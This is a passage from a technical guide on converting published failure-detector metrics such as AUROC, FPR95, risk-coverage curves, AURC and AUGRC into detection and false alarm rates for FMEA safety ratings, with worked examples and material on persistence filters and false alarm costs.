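The normal curves are an illustration, not a conversion table. Gneiting and Vogel found that a different family of curves fitted their practical examples better. They also show that a normal model with unequal standard deviations produces a ROC curve that is not concave, so the probability of failure does not always rise with the score. In the example with the wider spread, this happens below a score of about −1.2, where the network's most confident outputs are more likely to be wrong than slightly less confident ones.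 Only 0.7% of failures lie in this region, but no single threshold can catch them without rejecting at least 89% of the correct outputs.

### The two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Unlike AUROC, it describes one operating point. Under this definition, "positive" can mean either a failure or a correct output.

*RAT* (2025), a paper on detecting misclassified images, treats failures as the positive class. The true positive rate is the probability that the detector rejects a misclassified example, and the false positive rate is the probability that it rejects a correctly classified one. FPR95 is therefore the false alarm rate at a detection rate of 95%.

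*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) uses the opposite convention, with correct predictions as positives. At a true positive rate of 95%, the system accepts 95% of correct predictions, so the false alarm rate is 5%. FPR95 is then the share of misclassified examples that the system accepts, and the detection rate is 1 − FPR95. *Probing Network Decisions* (2025) and *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) use the same definition, and Jaeger and colleagues also count accepted correct predictions as true positives.

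An FPR95 of 24.8% therefore has two possible meanings:

| Positive class | What is fixed | What FPR95 measures | Operating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Detection rate of 95% | False alarm rate | 95% detection, 24.8% false alarms |
| Correct outputs | False alarm rate of 5% | Share of failures missed | 75.2% detection, 5% false alarms |

Both operating points lie on the equal-variance curve with an AUROC of 0.95. FPR95 is the same whether failures or correct outputs are the positive class, because swapping the detection rate with the share of correct outputs accepted leaves this curve unchanged. When failure scores have twice the standard deviation of correct-output scores, this symmetry is lost, and FPR95 is 34.9% with failures as the positive class but 15.5% with correct outputs as the positive class. One paper may therefore report a lower FPR95 than another only because it uses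 a different positive class.

The choice of convention also affects the rating, because on the intensive care scale 95% detection gives D = 1 and 75.2% gives D = 3. A team that mistakes the second convention for the first would record a detection rate the detector does not achieve at that threshold.

Some papers make this mistake possible. Lafon and colleagues report an FPR95 of 47.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but do not name the positive class when they introduce the metric. They train their detector with misclassified images labelled 1 and correct ones labelled 0, which suggests that failures are positive. In that case, the detector catches 95% of failures and rejects almost half of the correct outputs. If correct outputs are positive, it catches 52.6% of failures and rejects 5% of the correct outputs, and D on the intensive care scale changes from 1 to 5.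 The AUROC of 0.895 does not show which class is positive, because an equal-variance curve with this AUROC gives an FPR95 of about 45% in both cases. The team would have to check the evaluation code.

The same conversion works at other fixed recalls. At a true positive rate of r, the detection rate is r if failures are the positive class, and the false alarm rate is 1 − r if correct outputs are the positive class.

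### Out-of-distribution inputs are not the same as errors

Research on out-of-distribution detection reports the same metrics, often with ordinary inputs as the positive class. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) does this for AUROC, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does so for FPR95. In the 2026 paper, FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. Subtracting FPR95 from 1 gives the detection rate for out-of-distribution inputs, but not for errors.

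In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. They simulated the detector by using the known label of each input. They tested two network architectures on three image data sets and combined each data set with nine sets of unusual inputs. Three of these sets contained unknown classes, three contained images with changes such as blur or extra brightness, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to cause errors.

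For unknown classes, the perfect detector's median detection rate for classifier errors was below 93%. The detector missed errors because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary test images, which the detector accepted by design. Detection rates were even lower for altered images and adversarial attacks. The detector also rejected many correct outputs, because the classifier could still recognise many of the altered images.

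One of their classifiers shows how large both problems can be. It was right on 93.7% of the original test images and on 80.4% of a moderately brightened version. Suppose that a test contains 10,000 images of each kind and the detector rejects exactly the brightened ones:

| | Original images, accepted | Brightened images, rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 630 | 1,960 | 2,590 |
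| Correct outputs | 9,370 | 8,040 | 17,410 |

The detector has an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of zero when scored against the out-of-distribution label. It has a detection rate of 1,960 / 2,590 = 75.7% and a false alarm rate of 8,040 / 17,410 = 46.2% when scored against the classifier's errors.

The detection rate also depends on the proportion of unusual inputs in the test. Suppose instead that these inputs belong to unknown classes, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. With 10,000 ordinary and 10,000 unknown images, a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94.1%. If only 1,000 out of 100,000 images showed unknown classes, it would catch 1,000 of 7,237 errors, or 13.8%. In a product that rarely encounters unknown classes, the share of missed errors could therefore be far higher than the 7% in the experiments.

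An out-of-distribution result supports a rating for an FMEA row only if the row's failure mode is that the classifier assigns a known label to an object from an unknown class. Every object from an unknown class then produces a failure, so the share of these objects that raise an alarm is the row's detection rate, as long as the unknown classes in the test resemble those the product will encounter.

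Guérin and colleagues also compared six actual detectors. The detector that caught the largest share of errors did not catch the largest share of out-of-distribution inputs, so scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs are an unreliable guide even for choosing a detector.

### Converting a published result

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) report both AUROC and FPR95 in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* and state that errors are the positive class. They test whether a detector can find wrong steps when a language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, solves problems step by step. They first replace parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret. They then graph how these components influenced the output at each step, and train a classifier on features of the graphs to predict whether a step is wrong. In the arithmetic test, a program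 checks each step, so the failure labels do not depend on human judgement.

For arithmetic, the method has an AUROC of 0.9247 and an FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% recall) of 37.09%. Errors are the positive class, so at this recall the detector would catch 950 of every 1,000 wrong steps and reject 371 of every 1,000 correct ones.

FPR95 fixes the detection rate at 95% by definition, and on the intensive care scale that rate gives D = 1. A team that copied the 95% into the worksheet would give the same rating to all eleven methods that Zhao and colleagues compare, including simple methods that reject more than 80% of correct steps. The rating is valid only if the product can use the threshold that detects 95% of errors and tolerate the resulting false alarms.

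FPR95 is higher in the other two tests, at 79.61% on school-level word problems and 79.17% on logical expressions. Only 0.2% of the logical expression steps are wrong, so out of 100,000 of them, the detector would catch 190 of 200 errors and raise about 79,000 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues do not present the method as a practical safeguard, because it requires too much computation.

If the product can tolerate only 5% false alarms, the team cannot determine the detection rate from the published AUROC of 0.9247 and FPR95 of 37.09%. At that false alarm rate, it could be anywhere from 0% to just under 95%. The equal-variance curve for this AUROC gives 65%, but that estimate depends on an assumption about the scores. The team would need the full ROC curve or the individual scores to get a measured value.

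As a check on that assumption, the next table compares published FPR95 values with those the equal-variance curve predicts from AUROC. Failures are the positive class in all six cases. The methods from *RAT* detect misclassified images, and those from Zhao and colleagues detect wrong arithmetic steps.

| Method | Source | AUROC | Predicted FPR95 | Reported FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT | *RAT* | 0.948 | 25.6% | 16.6% |
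| OpenMix | *RAT* | 0.921 | 36.3% | 28.8% |
| RegMixup | *RAT* | 0.913 | 39.1% | 39.7% |
| Graph-based method | Zhao and colleagues | 0.925 | 34.9% | 37.1% |
| Energy | Zhao and colleagues | 0.765 | 73.4% | 73.9% |
| CoE-C | Zhao and colleagues | 0.694 | 82.3% | 63.3% |

Three predictions are within about two percentage points of the reported values, and the other three are too high by 7 to 19 points. The equal-variance curve can give a rough estimate, but an error of 19 points is too large for a safety argument, and the AUROC doesn't indicate when such an error will occur.

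### Using AUROC to compare detectors

AUROC cannot supply a detection rate, but it can help in choosing between detectors when one ROC curve lies above the other everywhere. The detector with the higher curve then catches more failures at every false alarm rate and has a higher AUROC. If the curves cross, the detector with the higher AUROC can still be worse at the threshold the product needs.

This can happen with the two normal models that have an AUROC of 0.95. Their curves cross at a false alarm rate of 16.5% and a detection rate of 91.2%. The detector with more widely spread failure scores catches more failures than the other at false alarm rates below 16.5% and fewer at higher rates. A small improvement to either detector would give it the higher AUROC, but it would still catch fewer failures than the other over part of the range.

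Published results contain the same kind of reversal. Among the simpler methods in the arithmetic test by Zhao and colleagues, Energy has the highest AUROC, at 0.765. CoE-C has an AUROC of 0.694, but when set to detect 95% of errors, it wrongly flags 63.3% of correct steps, compared with 73.9% for Energy. CoE-C would be the better choice if the product had to detect that many errors.

AUROC can put two methods in the right order without showing how much they differ. OpenMix and RegMixup, two of the image methods in *RAT*, differ by less than 0.01 in AUROC, but their false alarm rates at 95% detection differ by almost 11 points. The classifier also makes different errors under the two methods. *Seeing Seizures* (2026) reports a similar case outside failure detection. Of two models that grade seizure severity, the one with the slightly lower AUROC (0.939 against 0.941) has the better macro-F1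 score (0.657 against 0.560). Macro-F1 combines precision and recall at a fixed decision rule and averages over the classes.

The comparison can also change with the mix of inputs. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 out-of-distribution detectors on a network that recognises handwritten digits. GradNorm had the highest AUROC on images with random noise, at 0.89, but scored 0 on images with inverted colours. MDS scored 0.62 on noise and 1 on inverted colours. Which of the two has the higher average AUROC depends on how many images of each kind the test contains.

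Testing each kind of input separately does not fully solve this problem. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) shows that a detector can have a higher AUROC than another in every group of inputs but a lower one when the groups are combined. This can happen because the combined AUROC also compares failures in one group with correct outputs in another.

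In one of their constructions, detector A scores outputs from three groups. Correct outputs score 4, 8 and 12 in the first, second and third groups, and failures score 5, 9 and 13. Half of the outputs in each group are failures. Within each group, every failure scores higher than every correct output, so the AUROC is 1. When the groups are pooled in equal numbers, the AUROC falls to 0.667, because some failures score lower than correct outputs from other groups. A second detector has an AUROC of 0.708 in every group and every mix, so it is worse than detector A within each group but better on the pooled outputs. A product that uses one threshold for all inputs would face the same problem, because no single threshold separates failures from correct outputs in all three groups.

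Such reversals occur in real data, though not usually. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared confidence scores for an image classifier on photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur. In the first half of the data, 14 comparisons had one score that was better for every type of corruption. In the second half, they confirmed 10 of these results for every possible mix of corruptions, while 3 remained unresolved and 1 reversed by at least 0.05 AUROC for some mix. They also compared 35 uncertainty methods for language models in pairs. In 66 comparisons, one method was better on each of the four tasks but worse on some combination of them. Adjusting each method's scores to have the same distribution on every task removed all 66 reversals.

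AUROC is therefore reasonable for an initial selection, when the team does not yet know which false alarm rate the product can tolerate. Once the team has a limit, it can use partial AUROC, which covers only part of the curve. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of robot failures, this is the average detection rate over false alarm rates from 0% to 40%:

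partial AUROC = (1 / 0.4) × ∫₀^0.4 detection rate d(false alarm rate).

The study counts a detection only if the alarm comes before the robot fails, so the result is more relevant to a system that needs time to respond.

For the two normal models with an AUROC of 0.95, the partial AUROC from 0% to 5% false alarms is about 60% with equal standard deviations and 79% with the wider failure scores, so it distinguishes two detectors with the same full AUROC. It is also a lower limit on the detection rate at the top of the range, because the detection rate never falls as the false alarm rate rises. The actual detection rates at 5% false alarms are 75.2% and 84.5%.

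Comparing detection rates at one fixed false alarm rate is even simpler. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) runs all robot failure detectors at a false alarm rate near 10% and compares the share of failed episodes that raise an alarm. The median false alarm rate in the tests was 9.7%, so the detection rates are close to comparable and need no conversion. However, they apply to whole episodes, so a team whose FMEA row concerns individual outputs would have to recount the alarms.

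## Converting risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows what share of the accepted outputs is wrong at each acceptance rate. If a team also knows the classifier's overall error rate, it can convert any point on the curve into a detection rate and a false alarm rate without assuming a distribution for the scores. Papers often report the area under the curve instead, but a team cannot convert that area into these two rates.

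### Building the curve

The testers sort all n outputs by confidence, starting with the most confident. They accept the first output, then the first two, and continue until they have accepted all n. At step k, the acceptance rate c is k/n, and the selective risk r is the fraction of the k accepted outputs that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots r against c. At its right-hand end the detector raises no alarms, so r equals the classifier's overall error rate e.

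In the running example, the detector accepts 93,596 outputs, of which 496 are wrong, so c = 93.6% and r = 496 / 93,596 = 0.53%. The example also lies on the equal-variance curve with an AUROC of 0.95, which gives the other rows of this table:

| Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00% | 0% | 0% |
| 96.9% | 0.83% | 60% | 1.9% |
| 93.6% | 0.53% | 75.2% | 5.0% |
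| 83.7% | 0.24% | 90% | 14.8% |
| 73.8% | 0.14% | 95% | 24.8% |
| 49.0% | 0.04% | 99% | 50.0% |

### Converting a single point

The detector accepts a share c of all outputs, and a share r of those is wrong. The product rc is therefore the share of all outputs that are wrong and raise no alarm. Since failures make up a share e of all outputs, the detector misses rc/e of them:

detection rate = 1 − rc/e.

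Alarms make up 1 − c of all outputs. Detected failures account for e − rc of this, which leaves 1 − c − e + rc for false alarms. Correct outputs make up 1 − e, so

false alarm rate = (1 − c − e + rc) / (1 − e).

With e = 2%, c = 93.6% and r = 0.53%, rc is 0.00496. The detection rate is 1 − 0.00496 / 0.02 = 75.2%, and the false alarm rate is (1 − 0.936 − 0.02 + 0.00496) / 0.98 = 5.0%. Both match the counts in the original table.

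The same formulas work on a published curve. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots a risk-coverage curve for a network tested on 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network is wrong on about 29% of all images, but on only about 6% of the more confident half, or about 300 images. If it accepts only that half, it rejects about 2,600 of 2,900 wrong outputs, a detection rate of 89.7%, and about 2,400 of 7,100 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 33.8%.

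If both published figures are correct to the nearest percentage point, the detection rate could be from 88.6% to 90.7%, which corresponds to a D of either 1 or 2 on the intensive care scale.

Rounding r adds more uncertainty to the detection rate when the classifier is more accurate, because an error in r changes the detection rate by c/e times as much. In the running example, c/e is about 47. If a paper rounded r from 0.53% to 0.5%, the detection rate could be anywhere from 74% to 79%. If the classifier's error rate were 0.2%, rounding r to the same precision would leave a range of about 47 percentage points.

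The error rate also has to come from the same test as the curve. If the team took e = 3% from another data set, the formula would give a detection rate of 83.5% instead of 75.2%. The risk r has to count wrong outputs. If a paper uses a graded error instead, such as how poorly a predicted outline overlaps the true one, rc/e is a share of the total error, not of the failures.

Some recent papers report points that can be used in these formulas, provided the papers also give e. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports selective risk at acceptance rates of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, sets a target selective risk and reports the acceptance rate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses selective accuracy, which is 1 − r.

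### Low selective risk with poor detection

Solving the first formula for r gives

r = e × (1 − detection rate) / c.

A low selective risk can therefore come from a good detector or from a classifier that rarely makes mistakes. The next table compares the running example with three invented alternatives:

| System | Error rate | Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
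| Running example | 2.0% | 93.6% | 0.53% | 75.2% |
| Better classifier, equally good detector | 1.0% | 94.3% | 0.26% | 75.2% |
| Better classifier, worse detector | 1.0% | 94.5% | 0.48% | 55.0% |
| Very accurate classifier, random alarms | 0.5% | 93.6% | 0.50% | 6.4% |

Halving the classifier's errors halves the selective risk, even though the detector catches the same share of failures. The third row has a lower selective risk than the running example, even though D rises from 3 to 5 on the intensive care scale. The detector in the last row raises alarms at random, yet its selective risk is below 0.53%.

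Fewer errors make the product safer, but the occurrence rating already reflects this. A team that also lowered the detection rating because the selective risk had fallen would count the same improvement twice.

In their benchmark, for example, Jaeger and colleagues compared two networks on photographs of house numbers, using the highest class probability as the confidence score for both. A vision transformer classified 97.7% of the images correctly, and a small convolutional network 96.1%. The transformer also had the smaller area under the risk-coverage curve (0.00402 against 0.00485, where lower is better), but its AUROC for failures was worse (0.902 against 0.929). Its curve was better because it made fewer errors, even though its confidence score was worse at separating them from correct predictions.

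### AURC and its variants

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all n steps:

AURC = (1/n) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ).

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still describes it as a popular summary metric.

A confident failure raises AURC more than an unconfident one because it enters the average early and stays in it. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) give the exact weight of a failure as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of outputs with no more confidence than the failure. The weight is 0.05 at the 5th percentile of confidence, 0.69 at the median and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it averages 1 over all outputs. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) points out that inverse focal loss, a function for training classifiers, uses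 similar weights.

Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because the detector has to accept failures once it has run out of correct outputs. Geifman and colleagues approximate this minimum as

optimal AURC = e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e),

which is 0.0002 for the running example and 0.048 for their CIFAR-100 network. They subtract it from the measured AURC to get excess-AURC, which they intended for comparisons across different problems.

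After the subtraction, the excess still depends on the classifier's accuracy. A random score has a selective risk of about e, the classifier's error rate, at every acceptance rate, so its AURC is also about e and its excess is −(1 − e) ln(1 − e). The excess is 0.020 for an error rate of 2% and 0.243 for an error rate of 29%. The second value is twelve times the first, even though both scores are equally useless.

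Papers also calculate AURC in different ways. Jaeger and colleagues found that one program treated outputs with identical scores as if they had a definite order, and that another let the risk drop to zero at the end of the curve. *ShiftGuard* uses the expected risk under a random order for tied outputs. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling the predictions from five test folds can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging the folds, because each fold has its own confidence calibration. A point on the pooled curve would also describe a mixture of five classifiers rather than the single classifier in the product.

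Ties also affect the operating point, because no threshold can separate outputs with the same score. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many of the transformer's confidence values to exactly 1. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, the transformer's AURC was 0.0035 at 32 bits and 0.00095 at 64 bits.

### Objections to the area metrics

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it reflects both the classifier and the detector. As an example, they compare ConfidNet, a separately trained confidence score, with MCD-MSR, the class probability averaged over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranked failures better, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.875. But the repeated runs made the classifier more accurate, at 75.5% against 73.3%, and MCD-MSR had the better AURC (0.067 against 0.073). Jaeger and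 colleagues object to excess-AURC because, like AUROC, it is meant to measure only ranking.

AURC is a sensible metric for choosing a whole system, but it combines accuracy with detector performance. An FMEA worksheet keeps these separate because accuracy affects the occurrence rating (O) and the detector affects the detection rating (D).

Three of the four people behind the earlier benchmark no longer recommend AURC. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), they and their coauthors argue that AURC gives confident failures far too much weight, and show that it can improve even when both accuracy and ranking get worse. They make the same objection to excess-AURC and to a rescaled version, normalised AURC.

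The two extreme detectors with an AUROC of 0.95 show how large the effect can be. Detector A ranks 4,900 correct outputs as the most suspicious, and detector B ranks 100 of the 2,000 failures as the least suspicious.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AURC | 0.0012 | 0.0081 |
| Selective risk at 93.6% acceptance | 0.53% | 0.11% |
| Detection rate at 93.6% acceptance | 75.2% | 95.0% |

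B is clearly better at the acceptance rate in the example, but its AURC is almost seven times as high. The 100 confident failures account for 98% of B's AURC. About 69% of B's AURC comes from acceptance rates below 10%.

Traub and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by ranking 13 confidence scores on six image data sets, once by AURC and once by their own metric. They repeated the ranking on 500 resampled versions of each test set to rule out chance differences. The top three differed between the two metrics on five of the six data sets.

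On CIFAR-10, DG-Res, a score that the network learns during training, had a more accurate classifier and better ranking than MCD-PE, which measures uncertainty over repeated runs. AURC still favoured MCD-PE because of a few confident failures with DG-Res. Only 4 of the 446 DG-Res failures were among the most confident 27% of images, and the images behind such failures were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. In the full comparison on this data set, DG-Res was eighth by AURC and third by the new metric.

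Those four images are 0.9% of the failures, so they could change the detection rate by at most 0.9 percentage points. At the product's threshold, the detection rate already counts each confident failure once, as a missed failure, though a safety engineer may still worry about these failures because no usable threshold catches them.

### Generalized risk

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, the probability that an output is both wrong and accepted. Selective risk is the probability that an output is wrong given that the detector has accepted it, so

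generalized risk = P(wrong and accepted) = P(wrong | accepted) × P(accepted) = rc.

In the running example this is 0.00496, or 496 undetected failures per 100,000 outputs. If g is the generalized risk, the conversion becomes

detection rate = 1 − g/e,

and the false alarm rate is (1 − c − e + g) / (1 − e). A low g on its own proves as little as a low r, because it can also come from an accurate classifier.

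A team may find this curve easier to use. It rises from 0 to e and never falls as the acceptance rate increases, because accepting more outputs cannot remove a failure already accepted. Dividing the curve's height at a given acceptance rate by e gives the share of failures missed at that rate. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) evaluates both generalized and selective risk for a classifier that refers uncertain scans to a radiologist.

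The area under this curve, AUGRC, is the average generalized risk over all acceptance rates. Traub and colleagues derive a simple formula for it:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × e × (1 − e) + e²/2.

The formula gives 0.00342 for the convolutional network on house numbers, which has an AUROC of 0.929 and an error rate of 3.9%. Traub and colleagues report 0.00344 for the same method and data set, and rounding could explain the difference.

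### Why the areas do not convert

AUGRC can be calculated from the error rate and the AUROC alone, so a team that knows both learns nothing more from AUGRC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) notes that when two confidence scores are compared for the same predictor, AUGRC and AUROC always rank them in the same order, because the accuracy is the same. In the paper's runs, AUGRC matched the formula to within 0.00001.

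Like AUROC, AUGRC therefore cannot supply a detection rate. Detectors A and B both have an AUGRC of 0.00118, despite their very different detection rates. This value means that 118 failures per 100,000 outputs pass unnoticed on average over all acceptance rates. The detector in the running example has the same AUGRC, but at its threshold 496 failures per 100,000 outputs pass unnoticed.

Because generalized risk never falls as the acceptance rate rises, AUGRC does set a minimum:

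detection rate ≥ 1 − AUGRC / (e × (1 − c)).

At an acceptance rate of 93.6%, this guarantees only about 8%, compared with the 75.2% that the detector actually achieves.

AURC contains different information from AUROC, but it also doesn't determine an operating point. Suppose detector C gives its highest confidence scores to 65,700 correct outputs, the next highest to all 2,000 failures, and the lowest to the other 32,300 correct outputs. Its AURC is 0.0081, the same as B's, and their excess-AURCs also match because their error rates are equal. Yet B catches 95% of failures with no false alarms, while C has to reject 33% of the correct outputs before it catches any failures.

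Published comparisons show smaller conflicts between the area under a curve and a single operating point. In one test in *One Score, Two Decisions*, one of two confidence scores did better over the whole curve, while the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at the 10% operating point, although neither difference was conclusive. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a policy with a small area under its risk curve as consistently safe at any threshold. It also reports an exception from its own experiments, where a policy with a favourable area did best at acceptance rates of 50–70% but missed more critical cases at 80%.

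Newer variants of AURC can be even harder to connect to a usable threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to detectors with two scores and two thresholds. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same acceptance rate, and the metric uses the pair with the lowest risk for each rate. The paper calls the result an optimistic bound. A team could claim a point on that curve only if it fixed the corresponding pair of thresholds in advance and measured the result on new data.

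*UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every acceptance rate, and so the same curve and area, even though their errors differ in seriousness. If a serious error swaps places with a minor one that ranked higher in confidence, every point on the curve stays the same, but the system now accepts the serious error at thresholds where it used to reject it. The converted detection rate would not change either, so the team has to repeat the conversion for each failure mode, using only that mode's failures in e and r.

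## What false alarms cost in availability

A conversion produces a detection rate and a false alarm rate for a given threshold, but only the detection rate goes into the detection rating. The false alarm rate determines whether the product can use that threshold at all. A false alarm rate of 5% can mean hundreds of false alarms an hour, because a camera system makes thousands of decisions an hour and nearly all of them are correct.

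### The share of alarms that are true

Only 23.5% of the alarms in the running example are true, meaning that the output was wrong. For a classifier with error rate e,

share of alarms that are true = e × detection rate / (e × detection rate + (1 − e) × false alarm rate).

The share of alarms that are true therefore depends on the classifier as well as the detector. If the team improves the classifier so that e falls from 2% to 0.2%, and both of the detector's rates stay the same, false alarms per 100,000 outputs rise only from 4,900 to 4,990, but true alarms fall from 1,504 to about 150. Only 2.9% of the alarms are then true, so a driver has more reason to ignore them even though the product is safer.

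A low share of true alarms doesn't prove that the detector is poor. In the example, 23.5% of alarms are true, almost twelve times the 2% that would be true if the detector raised alarms at random.

### False alarms per hour

Suppose the classifier makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. At the same error rate, 35,280 of them are correct, and 5% of those raise an alarm. This gives about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds, and the vehicle would barely move if each one triggered emergency braking.

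The availability lost to a false alarm also depends on how long the system takes to recover. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a monitor for networks of connected devices that stays in its alert state for at least 180 seconds, then returns to normal only after five normal readings in a row. Even at that minimum, 20 evenly spaced false alarms an hour would keep the monitor in its alert state permanently.

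### Requiring several alarms in a row

A common remedy is a persistence filter, which passes on an alarm only after several in a row. *Closing the Loop* requires three. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) describes the rule as a counter that adds one for each positive reading, resets to zero on a negative one, and triggers an alert when it reaches a set value.

If the readings are roughly independent, requiring K alarms in a row reduces a false alarm rate of α to about α^K, as *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes, though each true alarm also comes at least K − 1 readings later. For the running example with K = 3,

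0.05³ × 36,000 = 4.5 false alarms an hour.

That is a 400-fold reduction. At 180 seconds each, the remaining false alarms would still take up 13.5 minutes of every hour.

The filter also removes true alarms. If a failure lasts three frames, the detector has to flag all three, and the chance of this is 0.752³ = 42.5%. Without the filter, it would flag at least one of the three in 98.5% of cases. Longer failures give the detector more chances to produce three alarms in a row:

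| Length of failure | At least one alarm | Three alarms in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 75.2% | 0% |
| 3 frames | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| 5 frames | 99.9% | 63.6% |
| 10 frames | Almost 100% | 91.7% |

On the intensive care scale, the filtered detector would get D = 6 for three-frame failures and D = 1 for ten-frame failures. A team that uses a persistence filter therefore has to know how long the failure mode lasts before it can convert the detector's metrics into a detection rating.

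### Why correlated frames break both figures

These calculations assume that frames are independent, but neighbouring video frames show almost the same scene. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that the chance of detecting an object is correlated over time because it depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings. The same reasoning should apply to a failure detector. Low sun that raises the suspicion score in one frame will probably still raise it a tenth of a second later.

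Suppose the false alarm rate is still 5%, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The chance of three in a row is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2%, compared with 0.0125% for independent frames. The false alarms come in about 360 bursts an hour, and 64% of the bursts last at least three frames. So about 230 false alarms an hour get through the filter instead of 4.5.

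Correlation also changes the detection figures. In the extreme case, the detector reacts the same way to every frame of a failure, so it catches 75.2% of failures that last at least three frames, however long they are. This is higher than the 42.5% calculated for three-frame failures but lower than the 91.7% for ten-frame failures, because additional frames no longer give the detector another chance.

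The effect also varies with conditions. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception in automated driving, addresses hazards that arise from a sequence of errors, although the perception component processes single frames. For example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle can lead to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn. The proposed safety case uses a formula to relate the probability of an error in a single frame to the probability of a sequence of errors. This formula can differ between conditions because some, such as rain, can cause a series of errors.

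In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the share of runs without a collision rose with the share of frames in which the car detected the other vehicle, but only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Those gaps were perception errors, not missed alarms, but a failure detector's misses could also matter more when they occur close together.

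A team can avoid the independence assumption by replaying complete recorded drives through the detector and filter and counting the alarms. It can also set a limit on false alarms for the whole drive in advance. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for a learned function meant to show that a system will stay out of unsafe states. As long as that function is valid, the probability of any alarm during an episode is at most α. With one-hour episodes and α = 5%, at most one hour in 20 would contain a false alarm on average. This limit does not cover the detection rate, which the team would still have to measure.

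Measures against false alarms can be dangerous. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, covers an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's engineers had added a feature that suppressed planned braking for one second, to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The feature alerted the safety driver during that second, but she began braking only after the impact. The delay was fixed, unlike that of a persistence filter, but the engineers had added it for the same reason.

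### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

The false alarm rate counts rejected outputs but doesn't measure what happens to the vehicle afterwards. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three metrics that can cover both. The paper calls a failure detector a monitor, which avoids confusion when the network being checked is an object detector.

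Each output of the network receives two scores. The safety return measures how safe the system is after that output, and the mission return measures how much of its task it completes. Averaged over all test inputs,

Safety Gain (SG) = safety return with the monitor − safety return without it,

Residual Hazard (RH) = safety return of a perfect network − safety return with the monitor,

Availability Cost (AC) = mission return without the monitor − mission return with it.

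SG is the hazard that the monitor removes and RH is the hazard that remains, so SG + RH is the hazard of the network without the monitor.

The simplest way to assign the returns uses only error labels. The safety return is 0 for a wrong output without an alarm and 1 for everything else. The mission return is 0 for a correct output with an alarm and 1 for everything else. The metrics then reduce to the counts from the original table, divided by the number of outputs:

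- SG = 1,504 / 100,000 = 0.01504
- RH = 496 / 100,000 = 0.00496
- AC = 4,900 / 100,000 = 0.049

RH is therefore the generalized risk from the previous conversion under another name, and SG + RH is the error rate e. This leads directly to an operating point:

detection rate = SG / (SG + RH) = 0.01504 / 0.02 = 75.2%,

false alarm rate = AC / (1 − SG − RH) = 0.049 / 0.98 = 5.0%.

Both formulas depend on these error labels. If the returns measure accidents or distance travelled instead, SG / (SG + RH) is the share of the hazard that the monitor removes, which can differ greatly from the share of wrong outputs that raise an alarm.

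### Scoring errors and scoring outcomes

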